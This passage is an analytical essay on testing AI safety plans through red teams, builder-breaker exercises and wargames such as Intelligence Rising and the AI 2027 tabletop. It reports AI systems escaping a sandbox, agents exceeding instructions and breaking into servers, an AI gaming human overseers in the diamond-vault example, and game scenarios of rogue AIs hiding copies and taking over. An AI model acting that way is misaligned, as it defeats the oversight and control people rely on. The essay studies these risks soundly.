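The controllers then refloated the ships and continued the exercise. They told Van Riper to put air defences where Blue could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He gave up command of the red team partway through, complaining that the exercise had become scripted, and Blue went on to win.

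The organisers defended reviving the force by pointing out that thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings on fixed dates, and that the command had other ideas to test besides the fleet's defences. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether a force killed on the first day should sit idle for the next thirteen, or come back to life and get thirteen more days of experiments.

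That is a good argument for refloating the ships, and doing so does not invalidate the first result. The restrictions on the red team are harder to defend. The controllers told Van Riper which aircraft he could not shoot at, so a safe landing was no evidence that the landing plan worked. The command later conceded in its own report that the constraints had tightened until the outcome was scripted.

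Van Riper's early victory doesn't prove that the concepts were bad, either. It depended on how the simulation modelled missiles and ships' defences, and a real fleet might have stayed further from the shore. It would have been sensible to debate those assumptions and run the attack again. An AI company could face the same choice if its red team defeated a safety plan in the first hour by, say, assuming that a rival had stolen the model. The company could reasonably set the theft aside to test the rest of the plan. But its report should then describe the theft first and explain that the plan passed the remaining tests only on the assumption that the model hadn't been stolen.

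### Propose and break

In 2021, the AI alignment theorists Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a procedure in which nobody can stop the critic from objecting. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. A "builder" proposes a way of training an AI, and a "breaker" describes a way the training could go wrong. The builder must then change the proposal or show that the breaker's story can't happen. One researcher can play both parts in turn.

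Their test problem concerned an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners see the vault only through cameras, which a clever thief could tamper with, so they want to train the AI to tell them whether the diamond is really there. The obvious proposal is to reward it for correct answers in cases where people can check. The breaker replies that an AI could earn the same rewards by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Its answers would match those of a truthful AI throughout training and differ only when the camera footage was misleading, which is when the owners need the truth.

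Under these rules the breaker doesn't have to show that the bad case is likely. A builder who answers "that probably won't happen" without giving an argument loses the round. When the puzzle players found that their plan needed a doubtful assumption, they raised their estimate of its probability to 70%. The rules prevent this. A builder can still use the assumption, but must defend it with reasons other than the proposal's need for it.

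In early 2022 the center offered prizes for proposals and received 197. It awarded prizes to 32 of them for useful ideas, but none solved the problem.

A standard this strict rejects some methods that would work well in practice. Christiano and his colleagues accept this because they want a method that doesn't depend on luck, and because a round takes minutes while an experiment takes months. The rule is too strict for an organisation that has to choose among imperfect plans this year, because it would reject all of them. The organisation could keep the first half of the procedure, in which somebody must describe a specific way the plan fails, and then estimate how likely that failure is.

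A proposal that survives one of these exercises has been tested only against the problems an opponent could imagine, not against facts. If the proposer and the opponent share a blind spot, they will agree that the proposal is safe.

### Asking for a plan to attack

Critics can only attack a plan that has been stated. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that there was no adequate public plan for the possibility that AI could replace a leading laboratory's top researchers by 2027. He imagined a laboratory that expected to build AGI by then and would carry out any plan he gave it, provided the delay was no more than three months, and he wanted people to have a good answer for it.

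The conditions immediately rule out any plan that needs five years of research or a treaty. Hobbhahn's draft relied on measures that companies could take quickly, such as tighter security, closer monitoring and keeping AI systems that reason in words people can read. It also made the assumptions it depended on fairly clear. For example, a large part of the monitoring would be lost if developers moved to systems whose written reasoning no longer reflected what the systems were doing.

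Researchers outside the main laboratories produced several of the most complete plans over the following months, though not all of them were replying to Hobbhahn. Joshua Clymer described what a responsible company should do and listed three acceptable outcomes: handing safety research over to trustworthy AI, helping to bring about a long coordinated pause, or deliberately dropping out of the race. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, instead asked what ten concerned employees could achieve inside a rushed company that gave them little computing power and even less attention. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt later set out four plans for situations ranging from one in which governments agree to slow down for years to one in which the leading company hardly cares about safety.

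Greenblatt's arrangement makes the plans easier to attack because each one is labelled with the amount of political will it needs. A critic can grant that his first plan would work and still object that nobody will get that much cooperation. An author who presents only one plan can switch unnoticed between claiming that it would work and claiming that it will happen.

The laboratories have been less direct. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper on its approach to AGI safety that listed the beliefs behind it, including the belief that AI abilities would not leap suddenly without a matching increase in computing power or research effort. Outsiders can dispute that belief and check it as new systems appear. But the paper is mostly a research agenda and doesn't commit the company to specific actions by specific dates.

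In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published grades that a panel of outside experts had given to seven AI companies. None got better than a D for its planning against existential risks. One reviewer said that no company had anything like a coherent, actionable plan for keeping human-level AI under control. The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and a company may have plans that it doesn't publish. A low grade is also easy to dismiss because, unlike a loss in a wargame, it doesn't show which assumption failed.

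A review that METR published later that year was more specific. Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging the company's work or its users', and it let METR examine the argument. METR agreed with the conclusion but publicly disputed some of the reasoning. That is close to sincere dissent, from people who had seen the details. But Anthropic had invited the review, which covered a case about one existing model. The plans for much stronger models rest on less evidence, and METR's reviewers were not examining such a plan.

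## Role-playing a race to advanced AI

In the role-play game Intelligence Rising, four or more teams pursue their own plans at once, and any of them can wreck the others' plans. Reviewers and red teams usually attack one plan at a time. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had the idea for the game in 2017 after playing in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which "did not end well" according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. He and his colleagues have since run the game for AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students. A 2026 documentary has the same name, but the British Council (2026) credits its wargame to another designer, Marc Warner.

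### The rules

Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most teams have two or three people. A facilitator referees and narrates what happens. A game takes about four hours and has four to six rounds, each covering two years.

Every team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power (hacking ability) and budget. It also has a supply of "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power. In each round the teams negotiate, then each chooses two policy actions. At least one must be public, according to the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The actions are open-ended, so a team can propose a treaty, bribe a rival's engineers or blockade Taiwan. Each team also assigns its talent to research, openly or in secret.

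Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree's four levels contains two forms of transformative AI, which in this game means AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which the game treats as a single system pursuing goals, and the other is a collection of AI services that together can do as much as an AGI. Advances below the top level unlock products, military or political capabilities, and "concerns", which are harms the teams can try to limit.

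A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if one of its four scores stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody builds transformative AI without enough safety work.

### From a move to its consequences

Suppose the Alphabet team assigns three units of talent to a general language model early in a game. In the early version described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), each unit gives the team one die to roll, and in the slides a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet has a 70% chance of succeeding (1 − (2/3)³). A fourth unit would raise this to 80%, but the team could have assigned that unit to safety research instead.

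Alphabet uses its public action to announce a safety institute and its secret one to recruit Tencent's engineers. China's team secretly decides to hack Alphabet. Neither team knows the other's choice, because the facilitator resolves all the actions together. Alphabet's language model succeeds, which earns it another unit of talent and lets it develop an automated propaganda tool later. The hack also succeeds, but the facilitator tells only China, so Alphabet starts the next round believing it has a two-year lead.

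When a team is ready to deploy transformative AI, the facilitator nearly always asks whether it would rather delay. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll determines whether its system is safe. Several teams often reach this point in the final round, and each rolls separately. A single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two teams would avoid disaster 64% of the time and three teams 51%.

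### What three facilitators remembered

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their lessons from the game in the journal *Futures* in 2025. The study covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher had facilitated all of the games. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any, led the questioning. Each facilitator first wrote down alone what he thought decision-makers should know, which behaviours kept recurring, and how his own views had changed. The three then sorted their answers into groups together.

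Only 17 of the games have a report form completed afterward, so much of the study depends on memory. Most of its findings also use "often" or "in most games" instead of a count.

The most striking finding is less vulnerable to this problem. No team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety concerns, although many players knew the subject well and the facilitators had offered them the choice. Three people might misremember whether something happened in fifteen games or twenty-five, but they would probably remember a team that held off deployment at the last moment.

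Companies had usually neglected safety well before that point. They spent time persuading governments that AI safety mattered while putting most of their talent into building more powerful AI. As they approached the top of the tree, they hurried to do the missing safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it.

Government teams mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing transformative AI. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes turned to other issues afterwards. Players also seldom noticed that early policies would limit their later choices. American teams, for example, tended not to try to take control of an AI company until late in the game, when the company could be rich and influential enough to resist.

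Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. The victims often learned of it near the end, when a rival suddenly caught up. They had assumed their research lead would last and had not spent enough on security to protect it.

The teams then had little time to negotiate. Often, somebody broke an agreement drafted in the last minutes, and cyberattacks or war followed. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or build transformative AI jointly, at least one usually cheated. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

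### Separating the players' choices from the rules

Some of these patterns would have appeared with almost any players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The racing in the game is therefore no evidence of how real companies would behave. For each of five patterns, the table shows what came from the rules and what came from the players.

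| Pattern | Contribution of the rules | Contribution of the players |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | The designers built this in | Governments seldom acted early enough to prevent it |
| Companies leave safety until late | Safety competes with other research for talent, and the main safety test comes at the end | Companies chose when to do the work, and none delayed deployment |
| Rivals steal research | Teams can act in secret, and cyber power can win the game | Victims neglected their defences |
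| Agreements break down | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will cheat | Parties cheated, and had rarely made audits a priority |
| Players reject a future run by one company | None, since a company can win on budget alone | They found it unbelievable |

The rules of the game partly explain even the players' refusal to delay deployment. Suppose a company's system has a 60% chance of being safe now and would have a 90% chance after another round of work. There is a 50% chance that a rival will deploy first during that round, with a system that also has a 60% chance of being safe.

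| Result | Deploy now | Wait one round |
|---|---|---|
| The company wins | 60% | 45% |
| The rival wins safely | 0% | 30% |
| Everyone loses | 40% | 25% |

Waiting to deploy makes disaster much less likely, but it also makes the company less likely to win. A player who mainly wants the world to survive should wait. One who counts a rival's victory as a defeat should deploy now, and the rules encourage this attitude by giving a team no credit for a rival's safe success. The incentive to deploy is even stronger in the last round, because a team that waits can't win later.

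Real executives may think the same way about their rivals, in which case the game captures something important. But the players could also have just been trying to win a game in which no real lives were at stake. The designers could test this by letting every team share in a safe ending and seeing whether any team then chose to wait.

The same doubt applies to the broken agreements. A private question about cheating reminds players that they can cheat, and cheating in the final round has no lasting consequences. The rules make cheating harder if the parties have put effort into verifying the agreement. Players could have worked on verification in earlier rounds but seldom did, so their neglect of it is better evidence about their reasoning than the cheating that followed.

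The reason government players were so slow is less clear. They had only two actions per round, and the American team had to face an election every second round. The facilitators also thought these players struggled to come up with inventive policies. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a list of policies based on recent research into governing advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of the study. Comparing games with and without the tree would show whether a list of policies is enough to get government teams to act before harm appears. If it is, their main problem was a lack of ideas.

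The rules allow one company to dominate the world, so the players must have brought their disbelief in that outcome with them. It is the study's clearest example of such an assumption. It is less clear whether the players were mistaken. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that they may have been judging markets realistically, or may have found it hard to imagine something so unlike their own experience. They cite the East India Company in the 1700s as a precedent for a company holding such power. A strategist whose plan relies on governments staying in charge would have to explain why a company couldn't become that powerful again.

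### What OpenAI did in 2026

Unlike the company teams, OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. By mid-August it had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It announced another pause in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates that pause from September 20 to October 1.

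During that pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI, a leading company, delayed deploying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety in the middle of a race, which should make people wary of concluding from the game that companies will never stop. But the model was a new version of a product that OpenAI could release later, while the players were deciding whether to deploy a technology that might settle the race for good. Before that stage, the players also behaved less uniformly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams sometimes paused development before reaching transformative AI, and that this often prevented a catastrophe. OpenAI's training pauses look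 more like those earlier decisions.

OpenAI also had a reason to stop that players in the game seldom have, because its systems had misbehaved publicly and lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. In the game, the main test of whether an AI system is safe comes after the company has decided to deploy it. The game is therefore an unusually harsh test of a plan that relies on companies responding to early accidents. But the real pauses don't show that such a plan will work, because it also requires the accidents to be small and to come early enough.

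Other events were closer to the game. Company teams tried not to carry the burden of safety alone, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would join. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's later pause shows that it was willing to carry some of the burden alone, at least for eleven days. President Trump refused to start "putting on brakes" because the United States was ahead of China, and American government teams had often reasoned the same way. However, Condon reports that Trump had also just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers.

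### A pace the designers didn't believe

Avin and his colleagues made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to take rapid progress seriously, and a short timeline kept world politics recognisable. They listed the fast timeline as a limitation in their 2020 paper and explained this bias to players after every game.

By 2024 the game's designers had concluded, "to our chagrin", that its exaggerated pace of AI progress was closer to actual events than the pace they had expected. A strategist who needed time would have planned better by assuming the game's pace than by relying on the designers' forecasts.

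The designers learned this from the news. They couldn't have learned it from the games, because they had chosen the pace of progress in them. Their judgment is also informal, and they are assessing a technology tree they built. They haven't published a dated comparison like the AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027*, so others can't easily check how close the match was.

They were less successful at predicting who would lead. The companies in the game were large ones such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks. In reality, much smaller companies such as OpenAI produced many of the best systems. The designers had chosen Microsoft largely because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and had implicitly assumed that the partnership would last.

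They did have some evidence for using so few teams. In early games they tried adding others, and found that teams without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it made little difference to the outcome. But this didn't justify leaving out start-ups, which had advanced research of their own. Players can now take the role of a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

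Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommend building narrower games. The charity that now owns Intelligence Rising has since helped present Science 2030, a narrower game about AI in scientific research that featured in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

### Who was playing whom

The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the study, regularly comparing notes as they went. They acknowledge that this let them steer the stories, even unintentionally. They hoped other teams would run similar games so that people could compare the lessons. The AI Futures Project and RAND both have their own exercises.

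The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America. At least 39 of the 43 games included somebody who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to do so. That probably made the moves more realistic, but it also means many players arrived with similar ideas about AI risk. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk.

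Many players were uncomfortable portraying Chinese officials and companies. Even American players had trouble switching from portraying a Democratic president to a Republican one after an election. The facilitators saw no clear sign that the more confident performances were more accurate.

In the study's games, the players representing China tended to treat safety as a priority and to behave more predictably than the American team. This shows how a mostly Western group imagines the Chinese government, which may behave quite differently in reality. Yet the facilitators report that over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected Western countries' independence. Part of their argument is that losing a race is much better than a global catastrophe, a value judgment that doesn't depend on the game. But the games aren't enough evidence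 to expect that a Chinese victory would be relatively safe.

Some experimental evidence supports role-play as a way to predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very poor at forecasting what the parties to a conflict would do when they only imagined themselves in the parties' place. Groups who acted out the conflict did much better. However, the researchers could compare those predictions with what really happened. The endings of Intelligence Rising can't be checked this way, and its players take roles in a situation that no government has yet faced.

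### Whether the game changes minds

The facilitators believe playing can change people's views a great deal. Players tended to arrive fairly confident about how AI would develop and to leave with more respect for the uncertainty. During a game, their worries usually moved from privacy and biased algorithms to catastrophe.

The game would produce the second change anyway, because its technology tree leads to more dangerous systems and players must deal with whatever comes up. One of the designers' stated aims was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. If players leave more worried, the game has succeeded as teaching, but this doesn't show that their new views are more accurate.

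Gruetzemacher and colleagues described these as impressions and promised a more rigorous study using surveys and interviews. CSER has also described surveying players before and after the game, and said papers would follow "shortly". As of December 2026, no results seem to have appeared.

The results would be more useful if the surveys had asked about particular assumptions. Before the game, players could estimate how likely a leading company is to keep its best model from being stolen for two years, then answer again right after it and a few months later. The researchers could ask the same question of people who had spent four hours reading about AI security. If only the players lowered their estimates, the game would have changed minds in a way that reading didn't, and the next two years would show whether the players were right to lower them.

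## How premises and referees decide what a game finds

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise that begins partway through *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. The organisers choose the opening situation, the roles and the pace, and a facilitator decides what each move achieves. Players make many surprising choices within those limits, so observers can easily credit them with results that the organisers had mostly settled beforehand.

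The AI Futures Project has held more than 30 of these sessions, according to its *About Us* page. Each lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people, who have included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is close to a robust prediction. They doubt that governments will intervene much before then, or that any company's security will be good enough to keep China out.

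A newer version opens in January 2028. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, the leading company's managers and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator plays "Reality", acting for the rest of the world, ruling on contested actions, and rolling dice when an outcome is uncertain.

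Suppose the president orders a company to shut down its AI, and the company secretly keeps one copy running. The facilitator gives inspectors a 60% chance of finding the copy and rolls, and they don't find it. The players decided to give the order and to hide the copy, but the facilitator chose the 60%. A plan that needs four rolls to succeed will work 13% of the time if the facilitator sets each chance at 60%, and 41% of the time if the facilitator sets it at 80%.

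Most sessions reach superintelligence, and all involve cyberattacks. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in world war. We can learn little about how governments would behave from the cyberattacks and superintelligence, because the story opens just after a theft and the organisers set the pace of AI progress. The wars are more informative because players had to bring them about, though the facilitator still decided what each provocation led to.

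### A cautious America and a cautious China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two versions of the exercise. In one, the American government was far more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than he expects. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the alarmed and competent government was China's, which considered both existential risk and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

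Kwa attributes the difference to what each country could do without a deal. When the United States proposed the pause, it could otherwise have won the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was glad to sign almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposed the pause, it had less computing power and influence, and nothing to offer a leading country that didn't fear a takeover.

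Invented numbers make this argument easier to check. Suppose the future is worth 100. If nobody pauses and AI stays under control, the United States gets 80 and China gets 20. If AI takes over, both get nothing. A pause removes that danger and leaves the full 100 to divide. An alarmed government puts the chance of a takeover at 30%, and an unworried one at 2%.

| Alarmed government | United States expects without a deal | China expects without a deal | Surplus a deal could share |
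|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| China | 78.4 | 14 | 7.6 |

A 70–30 split leaves both countries better off when the United States is alarmed. If only China is alarmed, the United States will accept nothing below 78.4, so China can get at most 21.6. That is still more than the 14 China expects without a deal. But the China in this game had ruled out American dominance, so it couldn't make the one offer that might have worked. The AIs' victory therefore came partly from a premise about what China would tolerate. A version in which China accepts second place would be worth playing.

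The "Optimal China" game also started late, about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. China's defeat could be due to its bargaining position, the late start or the players' choices, and one game isn't enough to separate these causes.

One run of each version is also very weak evidence about how often the humans would win. If humans won half of all games regardless of which government was alarmed, Kwa's pair of results would still occur a quarter of the time. If humans won all of five games with an alarmed America and none of five with an alarmed China, chance would be a poor explanation, because five wins randomly distributed over ten games would fall that way only once in 252 times.

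The version with a cautious America resembles the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Semafor describes the group as advocating a temporary pause. Designers who play out their own recommendation can influence the result through their choice of premises, without cheating. If they start with an alarmed, competent president, they can learn whether China would sign and whether the pause would hold, but not whether such a president is likely, and the plan needs one. Kwa stated this premise openly, but a summary that mentioned only the easy win would make it look as if the game had tested it.

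### Nobody can play a superintelligence

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, played the AI in one session. He began by rolling dice for its values, which gave him an AI that would choose its own survival over doing right by people if it had to pick one. He then had to play a superintelligence, and he expected all his plans to be worse than a real one's.

When the player in the AI role misses a good move, the humans' plan looks safer than it is. Nobody in the group's games had tried the backdoor or the stolen copy that a reader of *AI 2027* proposed, and Kokotajlo thought the players might have lacked imagination. So a move's absence from thirty games is poor evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't make it.

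Players can also make the opposite mistake and credit the AI with moves that nobody has specified. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a session in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players took a few months to shut down AI worldwide. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed at the end that they had lost, because the AI would probably find some way to expand its power, perhaps one they would never think of.

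They may be right, but nothing in the game showed it. Players who believed that people could contain an AI on a few computers would have called the same ending a victory. A more useful lesson is that the players had also switched off every AI that might have helped them against the rogue one, a decision that planners can reconsider.

Kwa is similarly unsure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in his games, which could take over the world early by persuading people. A commenter questioned the number of AIs, expecting thousands or millions with separate goals instead of a handful. Someone replied that it was reasonable to represent only a few, because the five largest groups of AIs in the game had controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. But that figure came from the game itself, so it doesn't independently support the organisers' setup.

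### The referee as the dominant player

A referee who must rule on a dozen people's moves in half an hour can't think about any of them for long. One participant in the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, had also played a similar 90-minute game and thought they had learned about as much from the shorter one. They wanted to trust both games to respond accurately to creative strategies, but both seemed limited by the game master's need to make quick decisions. This problem most affects people with original plans, because a referee is least likely to have a considered view of something nobody has tried before.

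Military wargamers have dealt with this problem for two centuries. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian wargame Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, reviews what specialists have concluded since. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, calls the referee "the dominant player", because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees. He recommends analysing referees' behaviour the same way as players'.

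His working group contrasted a valid game with one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". It listed reliance on a single method of making rulings as one barrier to validity. Other specialists found that umpires lose track of their own assumptions and let events break the game's rules. They advised umpires to record the main assumptions behind each assessment. A British defence handbook recommends rotating referees and having someone challenge their rulings. Restrictions on players can also decide a result, as when the controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 forbade the red team to fire on landing aircraft.

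The wargame designer Tom Mouat has a simple way to keep one person from controlling the odds. Every participant estimates the chance of success separately, then all reveal their estimates at once, and a small group uses the median. The organisers also record the spread, because a median of 50% reflects much more agreement when the estimates run from 45% to 55% than when they run from 10% to 90%. AI Futures facilitators could do this for the few rulings that decide a game, though it wouldn't correct a belief that everyone in the room shares.

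A single game can still support some conclusions. Downes-Martin considers the reasoning behind players' decisions more valuable than the decisions themselves. Others can also check that reasoning. In "Optimal China", missile strikes destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Suppose a month of Taiwan's chip production normally adds 3% to the world's computing power. If strikes destroy 80% of the existing stock, the same production adds 15% to what remains. This calculation holds however unlikely the strikes are, so a strategist can use it without trusting the referee.

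### A version for animal advocates

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a version of the exercise that the organisation rewrote to test animal advocates' plans. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played four rounds in Warsaw over three hours. The story opened in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa.

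Advocates' campaign against the system in Africa had little effect on consumers, who cared about price and availability. Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike worked briefly. Then American laboratories announced AGI, the employees became replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

The strike showed that plans relying on pressure from employees assume AI companies will keep needing their staff. Anyone with such a plan has to address that assumption, even if they find the rest of the story silly.

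The organisers' broader finding is weaker. They report that every run ended in escalation between the United States and China, with food security and the risk of war overriding animal welfare. But they had adapted the game from an exercise about an AI race between those two countries, and they kept the race in it. Because every run shared that premise, repeating the game couldn't confirm it. Next time, the organisers would make players spend more of their moves on animals.

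One participant also doubted that anyone playing the animal groups had prepared a proper strategy, but thought such games could help test strategies once the groups had some. The game may therefore have tested plans that people improvised in an afternoon more than the movement's actual plans.

### Playing the same game 48 times

Researchers can learn more by repeating a game and changing one premise at a time. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a crisis near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats faced a US carrier group that had a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second half, after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, they also randomly varied whether China wanted to escalate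 or preserve the status quo.

China's attitude changed what the experts chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, but even a study with 48 teams can detect only large effects. If half the teams had the accurate weapon and about half of all teams chose a given action, the two groups would have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. A dozen sessions of an AI exercise, each with different players and a different story, can support only much weaker conclusions.

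The researchers gave the same game to three language models, all now obsolete. Each model simulated whole teams of experts, in 80 games per set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the human experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the instructions called for discussion, and the researchers called this "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what a team did.

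Those models couldn't have replaced the players in Kwa's games, because his comparison depended on a government behaving differently when it was alarmed. A model that plays the same way whatever character it is given would probably have produced similar results in both versions.

### AI models as players

Later systems stay in character better, though not always well. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the CIA has used with In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The software can play characters, advise human players, judge results and repeat whole games automatically. In tests, a small model often favoured negotiation even when this didn't fit its character, while a larger one did so less.

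A model's instructions can bias it as much as its training. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone, and ChatGPT defended it with coast guard vessels, an oil export ban and staged video footage. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat or did anything wildly disproportionate, and specialists on Russia found it too rational.

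Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the designers' instructions, which penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home. If an alliance plan did well against this cautious Russia, its planners would learn little about how it would fare against a reckless one, which may be what they most need to know.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other and themselves. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. In games with a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose to 75%. Time pressure seems to matter a great deal, as it may have for China after its late start in "Optimal China", but the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios. The sample is also small. Claude and GPT-5.2 met six times, and Claude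 won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If Claude's three wins had been spread at random over the six games, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of all three falling in the games without a deadline.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), each of three models ran 30 simulated conflicts and played all six nations in every one. If a model is unusually quick to attack, all six supposedly independent governments will be too, and 30 repetitions will make that tendency look like a pattern in world politics.

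### AI models as referees

Contrary Research runs a role-play set in the world of *AI 2027* with an AI game master. It advertises that the game has no dice or luck, and that results depend on the quality of each team's strategy and negotiation. Without dice, results also depend on how the AI rates each strategy, and players can't easily tell whether a result reflects their own skill or the AI's ratings.

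Epstein measured how consistent such referees are. He took 378 moves from nine games about a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He kept the moves and die rolls fixed and changed only the referee. In one case, a player had claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, this was a success, but Gemini 3.1 Pro set a higher target and counted it as a failure.

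Rerunning the same AI referee changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it started from the rulebook's number and adjusted it, and 14% to 16% when it set the odds itself. Switching to another developer's AI changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to firmly establish that difference.

Anyone who checked only the overall success rate would have missed most of this. A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The reversals could still affect what the exercise appeared to find. This table shows in how many of the nine games each published finding occurred, with the last column covering all the AI referees, including reruns:

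| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Rulebook | AI referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone imposes a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The laboratory admits outside investigators | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| New agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

Epstein advises counting the rulings behind each finding before relying on it. That is sensible, but he offers the rule only as a hypothesis, and the finding with 11 rulings was steadier than the one with 15. AI referees also gave no useful warning about doubtful rulings. The panel's members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The spread of their estimates, which Mouat values in human groups, didn't indicate which rulings the panel would reverse.

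The experiment can't show which referee was right, because these moves have no correct outcomes. Epstein didn't give the same moves to human referees, who might be just as inconsistent. The players followed a script, so they couldn't react to a changed ruling. In a live game, one reversal could change everything after it. He was also testing an exercise made by his own organisation.

### What a thousand cheap runs add

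AI players and referees make it possible to repeat a game thousands of times. This averages out the luck of individual runs, but not a bias that the model brings to all of them. If *b* is the typical size of a model's bias, *s* the spread of single results and *n* the number of runs, the typical error of the average is:

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

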